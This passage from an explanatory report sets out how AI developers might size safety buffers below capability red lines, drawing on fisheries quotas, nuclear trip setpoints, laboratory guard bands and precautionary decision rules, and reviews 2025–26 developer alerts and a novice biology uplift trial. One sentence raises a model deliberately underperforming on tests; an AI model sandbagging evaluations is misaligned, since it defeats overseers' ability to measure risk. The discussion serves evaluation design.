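Here σ is the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm of the estimate, and 1.645 is the multiplier for a 5% chance of being wrong. If σ is 0.2, so errors of about 20% are typical, the precautionary biomass is 1.39 times the limit. The formula multiplies the limit rather than adding a fixed amount to it because errors in counting fish tend to grow with the size of the stock.

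An AI red line is an upper limit, and ICES has a matching rule for the upper limit on the rate at which fishing kills fish. Magnusson explains in *Fpa* that the exponent becomes negative in this rule, so the alert level is the limit × exp(−1.645 × σ). When σ is 0.2, the alert level is 72% of the limit.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council, which manages fishing off Washington, Oregon and California, uses the same kind of formula but accepts far more risk. It starts from the overfishing limit, an estimate of the largest catch the stock can sustain. It then chooses a probability, called P*, that the catch it allows will exceed the true limit, which nobody knows:

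acceptable catch = overfishing limit × exp(−z × σ)

The multiplier z depends on P*. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) gives the highest P* that its management plan allows as 0.45, and the council uses that value for many stocks. The reduction in the catch also depends on σ:

| P* | σ = 0.36 (the council's original figure) | σ = 0.54 (widow rockfish in 2027) | σ = 2.0 (stocks with little data) |
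|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4% | 7% | 22% |
| 0.40 | 9% | 13% | 40% |
| 0.20 | 26% | 36% | 81% |
| 0.05 | 45% | 59% | 96% |

A P* of 0.45 gives a small buffer because the chance of exceeding the limit is only 50% even with no buffer. The bell curve is highest in the middle, so a short step from the centre covers a lot of probability. Lowering the risk from 50% to 45% takes 0.13 standard deviations, while lowering it from 10% to 5% takes 0.36. In the running example, a 45% chance of a miss would give a buffer of 0.6 points and an alert level of 69.4.

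Under the cost-loss rule, a 45% risk of exceeding the limit makes sense only if exceeding it is about 2.2 times as bad as giving up the catch. That ratio may be reasonable for one year of slight overfishing, because it takes repeated overfishing to deplete a stock and the council can reduce the catch later. The council also cuts catches for reasons other than scientific uncertainty. In 2011, the buffer for scientific uncertainty took 4% off the limit for canary rockfish, but the plan to rebuild the overfished stock reduced the final catch limit to 17% of the overfishing limit.

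### Measuring error by repeating the assessment

The council's original σ came from *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011). A stock assessment is a statistical model that estimates the number of fish from catches, surveys and other data. Scientists redo it every few years, and each time they also re-estimate the stock in past years. Fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, for example, gave estimates of the 1985 breeding stock ranging from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes. They were all estimating the same stock in the same year, so the differences must be errors.

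Ralston and colleagues collected 81 assessments of 17 fish stocks. For each stock and year, they averaged the logarithms of the estimates and recorded how far each one was from the average. Across all the stocks, these differences had a standard deviation of 0.36, equivalent to a typical error of 37%.

The assessments reported much smaller errors, averaging 18%. An assessment calculates its error assuming its model is right, so it leaves out the error from choosing the wrong model. The latest assessment of a fish called the shortspine thornyhead reported an error of 9%, tied for the smallest of the 17, but the spread between the fish's three assessments was the largest, at about 116%. AISI's check of its cyber trend, which left out one AI model at a time, had a similar weakness.

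Ralston and colleagues called 0.36 a lower bound because it excluded errors in forecasting the stock and in estimating how much fishing it could sustain. They also treated the deviations as independent, although successive assessments reuse much of the same data. The council doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for stocks with little data. It chose these multiples by judgement, reasoning that scientists can't be more certain about a stock when they know less about it.

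The figures have since risen. *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits* (2019) examined how much the limits themselves varied between assessments, rather than using biomass as a stand-in. The council now uses 0.50 for a newly assessed stock with good data, such as widow rockfish, and increases it as the assessment ages. *Analysis of annual catch limit alternatives for widow rockfish* (Gertseva and Taylor, 2026) lists 0.5375 for 2027 and 0.875 for 2036. At a P* of 0.45, that increase raises the buffer from 7% to 10%.

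Old data are a bigger problem for species that change quickly. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *PFMC Decision Document* (2026) reports that scientists used a σ of 2.0 for Pacific sardine in the 2026–27 season because they had no new assessment and sardine generations are short. AI capabilities also change quickly, so a developer that postpones an evaluation should automatically widen its buffer, in addition to allowing for the growth it expects.

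The council also separates the technical decision from the policy decision. Its scientific committee determines σ, while the council chooses P*. Managers who want a larger catch therefore have to accept a higher risk openly and can't claim that the science has become more precise. An AI company could similarly have one group estimate its forecast errors and another choose the acceptable chance of a miss.

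### When the limit moves more than the buffer

In 2025, the overfishing limit for widow rockfish was 12,254 tonnes. The council's usual method put the 2027 limit at 4,916 tonnes, 60% lower, and the usual buffer would have reduced the catch to 4,596 tonnes.

The scientific committee recommended a different way of calculating the limit because the assessment had assumed a key figure for how well the stock reproduces instead of estimating it from data, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on 2027-28 Harvest Specifications* (2026). The committee based the limit on the catch the stock could support at 40% of its unfished size, which gave 6,239 tonnes. It accepted a catch of 6,238 tonnes, citing federal guidance that allows changes to be phased in. This left a buffer of one tonne and a P* of 0.4999.

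The council's *Groundfish Harvest Specifications and Management Measures for 2027-28 (Including Amendment 38)* records that it adopted this figure in June 2026. Even the larger catch was a 40% drop from 2026, and the *GAP Report on 2027-28 Harvest Specifications* (2026), written by the council's industry panel, predicted "devastating long-term effects" on fishermen, processors and markets.

The new calculation raised the limit by 1,323 tonnes, about four times the 320-tonne buffer it almost eliminated. If the usual method's limit was the better estimate, a catch of 6,238 tonnes has about a 67% chance of being too large. The council's choice may still have been reasonable, because Gertseva and Taylor project that the larger catch would raise the stock's highest chance of falling below 25% of its unfished size only from 24.2% to 24.9%. But their projection comes from the same assessment, so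 it can't be used to check whether the assessment is wrong. The committee said its approach applied only to this case and asked for a wider review before the council departed from its usual rules again.

The overfishing limit for sablefish changed even more. In 2025, the council's acceptable catch was 36,545 tonnes, 6.5% below the limit. That catch would be 2.4 times the 2027 limit of 14,935 tonnes. Some of the change may reflect a real decline in sablefish rather than an earlier mistake. Limits can also rise. California's limit for quillback rockfish rose from 2 tonnes to 13.

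### Errors that assessments share

Repeated assessments reveal only the errors that differ between them. If every assessment of a stock is 20% too high, they agree, so σ looks small.

Edgar and colleagues found evidence of such a bias in a study of 230 fisheries worldwide, published in *Science* in 2024. They compared scientists' original biomass estimates with later assessments' estimates for the same year. For overfished stocks, the original estimates were generally too high, and many reported recoveries were inaccurate. After allowing for this bias, they calculated that 85% more stocks than officially recognised had probably collapsed to below 10% of their historical maximum. The later assessments could be wrong too, so this method can find only the part of the bias that scientists have since corrected.

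A buffer sized for random error gives limited protection against bias. For an ICES stock with σ at 0.2, an estimate exactly at the alert level should mean a 5% chance that the true stock is below the limit. That chance rises to 12% if assessments are 10% too high on average, and to 23% if they are 20% too high. The bias was worst for overfished stocks, so the buffer was weakest where managers most needed it. AI testers could have the same problem if they consistently fail to draw out the abilities of the strongest models.

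### Nuclear plants and the 95/95 standard

A nuclear reactor's protection system acts automatically when a reading such as pressure reaches a value called the trip setpoint. US regulations require a setpoint that lets the system correct the problem before the plant reaches its safety limit. Engineers first work out the analytical limit, the value at which the response has to begin. They then subtract an allowance for instrument error:

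trip setpoint = analytical limit − total instrument uncertainty

(For a reading that is dangerous when it is low, they add the allowance instead.)

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses an International Society of Automation (ISA) standard for calculating this allowance. The ISA reaffirmed the standard in 2025. For each independent source of random error, engineers must find a range that covers 95% of errors with 95% confidence, known as the 95/95 criterion. They usually combine these ranges by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, then add any consistent bias in full.

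Suppose the analytical limit is 160 bar, and the 95/95 allowances are 1.2 bar for the sensor, 0.9 bar for drift and 0.8 bar for the calibration equipment. Their root sum of squares is 1.7 bar. If the sensor also reads 0.5 bar too low, the total allowance is 2.2 bar and the trip setpoint is 157.8 bar.

The tolerance bound in the running example applies the same 95/95 standard to eight forecast errors and gives a buffer of 15.9 points. The nuclear standard also covers cases where engineers have too little data for a statistical estimate. They must choose a value that bounds the error, document their reasons and treat the value as a 95/95 figure. Reviewers can then challenge a specific value and the reasons for it, although this procedure doesn't make the value reliable.

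There has been disagreement about how to add up an instrument's drift, which is its gradual loss of accuracy between calibrations. Suppose a manufacturer states a drift of 0.25% every six months, and the plant calibrates the instrument every 24 months. If the drift always goes in the same direction, the allowance is 4 × 0.25%, or 1%. If each period's drift is independent of the others, the allowance is 0.25% × √4, or 0.5%. AI capability mostly rises between tests, so the square-root method would understate its growth.

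The plant also checks its instruments during calibration. If a reading differs from the expected value by more than a set band, in either direction, staff must immediately assess whether the instrument is working properly. Under the standard, engineers lean towards a small estimate of the instrument's error when they set this band, so that it doesn't hide a fault, but towards a large one when they size the buffer. An AI developer could also investigate any surprisingly large forecast error, even when the model scored lower than expected.

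The commission reports that inadequate allowances for drift and operating conditions have caused problems at plants, and that some setpoints may have let plants operate outside their permitted values. When plants introduced formal programmes to fix this, they found that the setpoints in their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineering calculations. Even a correct formula is not enough if staff enter a different number into the equipment.

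Nuclear plants can revise a setpoint without a licence amendment if the commission has approved their programme and method of calculation. A similar rule for AI would let a developer adjust its alert level as tests improve, but would stop it from changing the method to avoid an inconvenient alert.

### Guard bands in measurement laboratories

A laboratory that tests whether a product meets a legal limit has to allow for measurement error. Suppose drinking water may contain at most 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and the laboratory's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the laboratory passes every sample that measures 10 or less, a sample that measures exactly 10 will pass despite a 50% chance of being over the limit.

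The laboratory can set a lower acceptance limit, and the gap between the two limits is called a guard band. The standard method appears in JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), written by an international committee on measurement and also published by ISO/IEC (2012), the international standards bodies. If errors follow a bell curve and the laboratory has no other information about the sample:

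guard band = z × standard deviation of the measurement

A guard band of 0.8 micrograms gives a 5% chance of false acceptance. A common simple choice is two standard deviations, which lowers the acceptance limit to 9.0 micrograms and the chance to 2.3%. *Guard Banding*, a guide from the consultancy ISOBudgets, gives 2% and 5% as typical targets. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, includes worked examples in which an item passes only if the probability of false acceptance is below a stated maximum.

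Guard bands also increase the chance of rejecting a good product. With an acceptance limit of 9.0, a sample that really contains 9.5 micrograms will fail about 84% of the time, compared with 16% if the limit is 10. Metrologists call the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. For an AI developer, these correspond to the risk of a miss and the risk of a false alarm.

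A laboratory can also put the guard band above the limit. In a food-testing example from LabRulez's *Use of uncertainty in compliance*, the limit is 2 nanograms per gram, but the authority must be 95% sure that a sample exceeds it before rejecting the sample. The cutoff for rejection is 3.6 if errors are lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and about 3.2 if they follow an ordinary bell curve, so a sample that measures 3.3 passes under the first assumption but fails under the second.

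When the guard band is below the limit, a product passes only if there is evidence that it is safe. When the guard band is above the limit, a product passes unless there is evidence that it is unsafe. An AI company that responds only after proving that a model has crossed a red line has put its guard band above the limit, whatever size of buffer it claims to have.

### What AI developers can borrow

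These fields accept different levels of risk, which would give very different buffers in the running example. Ralston and colleagues also describe a rule for marine mammals that bases the permitted number of deaths on the 20th percentile of the population estimate.

| Rule | Accepted chance of being wrong | Buffer in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific groundfish | 45% | 0.6 points |
| Marine mammals | 20% | 4.2 points |
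| ICES precautionary levels | 5% | 8.2 points |
| Two-standard-deviation guard band | 2.3% | 10.0 points |
| Nuclear 95/95 standard | 5%, with 95% confidence | 15.9 points |

The last figure allows for having only eight past errors, while the others assume that the developer knows its standard deviation is 5 points.

The ICES fisheries formula suits quantities that grow by multiples, such as METR's time horizons. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.48 if the errors are lognormal. For a red line at 40 hours, the formula would give an alert level of about 18 hours.

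Developers can also copy the fisheries method of estimating σ from repeated assessments. If three teams test the same model independently and score it 58, 64 and 67, the standard deviation is 4.6 points. Doing this for ten models would give 30 scores, so a developer would learn about measurement error much faster than by waiting to see whether new forecasts were right. The developer would still need a forecast record to measure forecast error, and the teams would have to use different tools to avoid all making the same mistakes.

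AI developers can keep an old model and test it again with better tools, whereas fisheries scientists can't go back and count the fish of 1985. If a model originally scored 58 and now scores 67, the first test missed at least 9 points. Repeating this for several models would show how large the elicitation gap usually is and whether it is larger for stronger models, the way the bias Edgar and colleagues found was larger for overfished stocks.

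But a tonne of fish or a bar of pressure means the same thing every year, while AI developers replace their tests as models outgrow them. Costa's comparison of METR's old and new tasks showed that changing tests can make progress look faster. AI developers also have far fewer results to work from than the 81 stock assessments. Nuclear plants can repeatedly calibrate an instrument against a known reference. ISO/IEC's guard-band method requires a reasonable probability distribution for the measured quantity, which a developer with eight errors may not have.

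The limit itself is also less certain in AI. Engineers can calculate a reactor's pressure limit, and a regulator can write a limit for lead into law, but AI developers must choose a test score to stand for a red line. Fisheries are the closest comparison, because scientists there also estimate something they can't see and disagree about the limit. At an ICES workshop on a proposal to simplify the rules for setting limit biomass, one concern was that small populations may recover less well than scientists had thought.

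A fishery can often recover from a mistake if managers cut the catch in later years. An AI developer might not be able to undo the harm from crossing a red line without protections in place, so it would be safer to copy the Pacific council's way of measuring error but not the 45% risk it accepts.

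## What can be done when the error distribution is not known?

A developer that doesn't know the shape of its forecast errors can still set a buffer, but the buffer has to be much wider. If it knows only that the standard deviation is 5 points, it needs a buffer of 22 points to limit the chance of a miss to 5%, and 50 points to limit it to 1%. Some decision rules avoid probabilities, but following them means halting every run, however low the forecast. In practice, the developer has to judge how large an error is credible. It can make that judgement matter less by testing more often and forecasting less far ahead.

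### What eight errors can't show

A buffer sized for a 1% chance of a miss depends on errors that occur about once in 100 forecasts. A record of eight forecasts has a 92% chance of containing no such errors. The developer's recorded errors also come from older training methods, and a new method can change their size and direction. If no model has reached the red line, nobody has compared a forecast in that range with a result.

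*‘We simply do not know’*, an article by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. "Bounded uncertainty" falls between the two, where people know only that a probability lies within some range. A developer with eight errors usually faces bounded uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to weigh competing goals in such cases among the field's unanswered questions.

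### What heavier tails do to the buffer

Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks similar to the bell curve in the middle but has much heavier tails. Its width depends on a scale parameter, which plays the part of the bell curve's standard deviation. With both set to 5 points, the buffers are:

| Chance of a miss | Bell curve: standard deviations | t distribution: scale units | Bell-curve buffer | t buffer |
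|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 2.35 | 8.2 points | 11.8 points |
| 1% | 2.33 | 4.54 | 11.6 points | 22.7 points |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 10.2 | 15.5 points | 51.1 points |

This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because the standard deviation of this t distribution is 1.73 times its scale. If the true standard deviation is 5, the scale is 2.9 and the three buffers are 6.8, 13.1 and 29.5 points. The 5% buffer is narrower than the bell curve's, since a few huge errors account for much of the standard deviation and most others are small. But a short record usually contains none of the huge errors, so its standard deviation tends to be too low. The right buffers for a developer with eight recorded errors probably lie between the two sets of figures.

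The forecast record won't show which curve is right. If errors follow the t distribution with a scale of 5, there is a 62% chance that none of eight forecasts is off by more than 15 points. Under the bell curve the chance is 98%, so a record without large errors is only weak evidence for the bell curve.

Heavy tails also make it much more important to know L, the loss from an unprotected crossing. Raising L from 100 to 1,000 times the cost of a halt adds 28 points to the buffer under the t distribution with a scale of 5, compared with 3.9 under the bell curve. Estimates of L could easily differ tenfold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which is also a tenfold range. A developer would know much less about the damage from a disaster that has never happened than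 about cybercrime, which occurs every day.

### A bound for errors of any shape

Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of a large error without assuming any particular curve. It requires only the mean and the standard deviation:

chance of an error at least k standard deviations above the mean ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

To keep this chance at or below p, the developer needs a buffer of k = √(1/p − 1) standard deviations, which is 4.36 for a 5% chance and 9.95 for a 1% chance. In the running example, the buffers are 21.8 and 49.7 points, so the alert levels are 48.2 and 20.3. A model forecast to score 21 would set off the stricter alert, even though the red line is at 70. A 0.1% chance would require a buffer of 158 points, which is more than the test's entire 100-point range.

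The bound is so wide because it has to cover very odd distributions. In the worst case at 5%, forecasts are 1.1 points too high 19 times out of 20 and 21.8 points too low the other time. This resembles a problem a real developer could face, where a forecasting method works well until capability suddenly jumps.

It also shows a weakness in the bound. Cantelli's inequality holds for the true standard deviation, which the developer doesn't know. With errors like these, two-thirds of all eight-forecast records would contain only the small error, and a developer with such a record would calculate a standard deviation of zero.

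The buffer can be considerably smaller if we also assume that the distribution has a single peak, so that errors become steadily rarer on either side of the most common one. A related inequality then gives 14.0 points for a 5% chance and 33.0 for a 1% chance. This assumption is reasonable while training methods stay the same, but doubtful when a new method might either work or fail, since that could produce two clusters of results.

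### Rules that don't use probabilities

Minimax regret is a decision rule for people who have no probabilities at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* defines regret as the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst regret. If H is the cost of a halt, the regrets are:

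| | The model would reach the red line | The model would stay below it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 0 | H | H |
| **Continue** | L − H | 0 | L − H |

Halting has the smaller worst regret when H is less than L − H, which means L is more than 2H. This condition doesn't depend on the forecast, so minimax regret provides no buffer. For example, if a crossing is 100 times as bad as a halt, the developer should halt under this rule whether the model is forecast to score 10 or 69.

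Minimax regret halts a run when L is greater than 2H, as the cost-loss rule would if every run had a 50% chance of a crossing. *'We simply do not know'* calls it arbitrary to assign equal probabilities just because the real ones are unknown, and doing so here would also discard the forecast. The maximin rule, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, is stricter and halts whenever L is greater than H.

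A developer usually knows enough to do better. Suppose it believes its errors follow a bell curve but can only narrow the standard deviation to between 5 and 10 points. For a 1% miss chance, the buffer is then between 11.6 and 23.3 points. A forecast above 58.4 warrants a halt under any standard deviation in that range, and a forecast below 46.7 doesn't warrant one under any of them. Uncertainty about the standard deviation affects the decision only between those two scores, so a confirmatory test is most useful there.

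### Jumps and shared errors

A buffer cannot protect against a jump larger than the buffer. If the alert level is 60, a forecast of 59 raises no alert, but a model that beats that forecast by 12 points scores 71. The sharp rises that Lourie and colleagues found on some tasks could be jumps of this kind.

Suppose forecast errors follow the usual bell curve, but one run in 50 also gains an unexpected 20 points. The 11.6-point buffer, meant to keep the chance of a miss at 1%, would then allow a 2.9% chance. The developer would need a 20-point buffer to get back to 1%. But there is an 85% chance that eight past forecasts would include no such jump, so the developer would probably have no reason to widen the buffer.

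Using more tests doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose each test has its own random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, and all the tests share another error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single test then has a combined standard deviation of 5 points. Averaging 16 tests reduces the separate errors to 1 point but leaves the shared error unchanged, for a combined standard deviation of 3.2 points. If the developer looked only at how much the tests disagreed, it would calculate a standard deviation of 1 point and set a 1.6-point buffer, expecting a 5% chance of a miss when the true chance was 30%.

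Tests can miss the same risk even when different teams run them. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies' thresholds often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert, and evaluations may underestimate the risk by leaving experts out. If every test leaves experts out, adding more tests like them won't correct the underestimate. A model may also deliberately underperform on tests, which could lower all its scores together.

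A developer might look for a shared error in its cyber tests by comparing an automated test with a trial in which experienced attackers use the model. If the two disagree by 10 points, the developer learns more than it would from ten more automated tests that agree.

### Does precaution forbid every choice?

When nobody can calculate the chance of a disaster, people often appeal to the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts a weak version, in which a lack of conclusive evidence is no reason to refuse to regulate. He rejects the strong version, which demands regulation of any possible risk even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the strong version forbids all of them. An AI developer that continues training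 might cross the red line without protection, but if it halts, a less careful rival might cross first.

One version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein lists closely resembles a buffer. It requires a margin of safety that keeps an activity below even a level at which nobody has found or predicted harm. He notes that the margin could be small, to cover likely risks, or large enough to prevent the worst case. He also warns that applying several margins at once could increase other risks, for example by leading people to switch to more dangerous products.

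The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply to Sunstein's charge, which is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers and that the harms of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids the charge by limiting when the principle applies. In his 2006 version, people should follow maximin only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes
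- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes they consider are realistic

A two-week halt comes closer to meeting these conditions than a permanent ban, because the developer gives up much less. But the size of the buffer depends mostly on the condition about realistic outcomes. If the largest realistic forecast error is 15 points, a model with a forecast below 55 cannot realistically reach the red line, so maximin no longer requires a halt. Gardiner's rule then gives a 15-point buffer. If the largest realistic error is 40 points, the buffer is 40. The rule doesn't require probabilities, but someone still has to decide which errors are realistic.

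Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Many other rules would also recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so the case gives little guidance when the sacrifice is large. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that Gardiner has found the core of precaution, and argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better.

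Steel's answer to Sunstein is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that the reasoning behind a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least burdensome of the precautions that pass this test. Suppose a developer's rule is to avoid any action that could credibly lead to an unprotected crossing. If the main harm of a halt is lost revenue, the rule supports halting. If a halt could credibly lead a rival to cross the line without protection, the same rule counts against halting, and the developer has to find another precaution, such as adding safeguards while it continues. Efficiency favours a confirmatory test over a halt when both would give the same protection.

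Proportionality answers the objection that precaution leads to paralysis better than Gardiner's conditions do, because it still applies when precautions are costly. But it doesn't produce a number and can be hard to apply. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, criticizes him for leaving "catastrophic" vague. It also argues that his approach could count the same harm two or three times, because cautious scientists would report to cautious regulators who apply a cautious rule.

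A developer could make the same mistake with a buffer. Suppose the forecasting team adds 8.2 points to its central estimate to limit the chance of a miss to 5%, and managers who don't know this subtract another 8.2 points from the red line. If errors follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 5 points, the total margin of 16.4 points makes the chance of a miss about 1 in 2,000 instead of the intended 1 in 20.

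Supporters of AI regulation have used precautionary arguments too. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin approach. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", a narrower rule for the worst dangers, to justify regulation without conclusive evidence. Sunstein is less hostile to precaution than his 2003 argument might suggest. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary benefits. But he accepts strong protective measures where a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much to give up for a wider buffer than about whether to have one.

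### Practical ways to set the buffer

The simplest method is to calculate the buffer in the usual way and multiply it by a safety factor chosen in advance. Doubling the 10.0-point buffer from the prediction formula gives 20 points. If the true standard deviation is 5, the chance of a miss at the alert level is then about 0.003% under a bell curve and at most 5.9% for errors of any shape. So a factor of two nearly achieves the original 5% target without any assumption about the shape of the errors. But if the true standard deviation is 8, that maximum rises to 14%.

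A safety factor is easy to check and hard for managers to adjust for one inconvenient model. It also causes many false alarms. With an alert level of 50, all 400 runs in the earlier example would set off the alert, so a confirmatory test would make more sense as the response than a halt.

The margin can also widen with the length of the forecast. As with drift in nuclear instruments, how fast it should widen depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for forecasts three months ahead. If each month brings independent surprises, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time and reaches 10 points after a year. If the developer has the rate of progress wrong, it grows in proportion to time and reaches 20 points. The 5% buffer for a one-year forecast is then 16.4 points in the first case and 32.9 in the second, assuming a bell curve with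 a known spread. AISI's early cyber forecasts went wrong because the rate of progress changed, so the wider margin looks safer.

Developers can also ask experts to judge the distribution. For example, they might ask what score a model has only a 1% chance of exceeding when its forecast score is 60. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes a similar approach to harm. The researchers chose the values in its cyber model themselves, but would like to replace them with estimates from IDEA, a structured process in which experts make estimates, discuss them and then revise them. For biological risks, the researchers found too little evidence to propose a number.

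How a developer combines expert opinions can matter as much as the opinions themselves. Suppose four experts believe the standard deviation is 5 points and a fifth believes it is 15. Averaging the five standard deviations gives 7, which requires a buffer of 16.3 points for a 1% chance of a miss. If the developer instead averages the chances of a miss implied by each expert's view, it needs 24.7 points. With that buffer, the fifth expert sees a 5% chance of a miss and the others see almost none, so the average is 1%. The wider buffer is safer because it allows for the possibility that the fifth expert is right. The developer should also ask the experts for their reasons, because nobody will be able to check a 1% judgement against results for many years.

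Testing more often reduces how much the developer needs to know. In the earlier example, the buffer was 18 points for a model that gained 2 points a month, with a test every three months and a month to respond. If growth unexpectedly tripled to 6 points a month, a model just under the alert level could gain 24 points before the developer stopped it, and would cross the red line even if every test were accurate. With monthly tests, it could gain 12 points, leaving 6 for error.

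More frequent tests can also catch a rapid rise partway, unless it happens entirely between two tests. They can't catch a gain that appears only when someone gives the finished model better tools. Despite these limits and the extra false alarms, testing more often seems a better first response to an unknown error distribution than a very wide buffer. It limits the effect of a wrong growth rate, and each extra forecast and result helps build the record that the developer lacks.

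## Have the precautionary alerts of 2025 and 2026 proved right?

Between May 2025 and August 2026, AI developers raised at least six alerts without proof that a model had crossed a red line. OpenAI's later tests confirmed the alert about GPT-6 Astra. Google concluded that two of its models had set off an alert without reaching the critical level. The other three are unresolved. A laboratory trial published in February 2026 found that AI gave novices little help with biology, but it was too small and too unlike a real attack to show that the biology alerts were false.

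| Model | Alert | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Weapons, May 2025 | Release with ASL-3 safeguards | Unresolved |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biology, July 2025 | Release with "High" safeguards | Unresolved |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Cyber, November 2025 | Safeguards, and extra tests for the next model | Below the red line, according to Google |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyber, February 2026 | Release with "High" safeguards | Unresolved |
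| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Cyber, February 2026 | Safeguards kept in place | Below the red line, according to Google |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyber, August 2026 | Slower development, more tests, a pause for some internal work | Confirmed, according to OpenAI |

### The biology alerts

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters against weapons-related answers and stronger protection against theft of the model. The company had not yet determined whether the model needed these measures, according to its *Activating ASL3 protections*. Anthropic had expected since its previous model that one of the next few might need them.

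Part of the evidence came from a trial that Anthropic describes in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable. The result was below this limit, but too close for the company to rule out that the model had crossed it.

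That was a reasonable decision with groups this small. Anthropic gives a spread of 13 points for both groups. If this is the standard deviation between participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, and the chance that the true ratio was above 2.8 is roughly 29%.

Anthropic also set an upper limit of 5 times the control group's score, beyond which the model would add significant risk. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the control group scored 25%, which puts this limit at 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the trial could cast doubt on a model's safety but could never show significant risk by this measure.

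Other tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the dangerous ability and one above 80% as showing it. The model scored 83% on one task and 72%, between the two thresholds, on the other. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

OpenAI issued an alert that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, might have reached the "High" level in biology, the point at which a model can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence of this, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). But earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI argued that several small improvements could together take a model across it. On ten very hard biology questions that depended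 on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for an earlier model, o3. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and its mistakes could have set a semi-experienced user back by months.

Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight companies and found no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. They argue that a low score on these tests is good evidence that a model is safe, but a high score doesn't show that it is dangerous, because the test may have been too easy.

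Neither company has since changed its position much. Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. In July 2026, it was still applying them to a later model, Claude Opus 5, which it said it would "treat" as able to help make known types of weapon. OpenAI also rated GPT-5 High in biology without definitive evidence.

### What the laboratory trial showed

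*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial held in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

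The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The AI group also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group.

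The trial is relevant to the first alert because Claude Opus 4 was among the available models and none of them had safety classifiers switched on. It is evidence against a large benefit for the average novice. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. With a 5% false-positive rate, the test would give a negative result 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and 95% of the time if it made no difference. The negative result should therefore lower that person's belief in a doubling only from 50% to 40%. For a tripling, belief should fall from 50% to 22%.

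The upper limit of 2.62 is below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic compared average marks for a written plan, while Hong and colleagues compared people's chances of completing a laboratory task.

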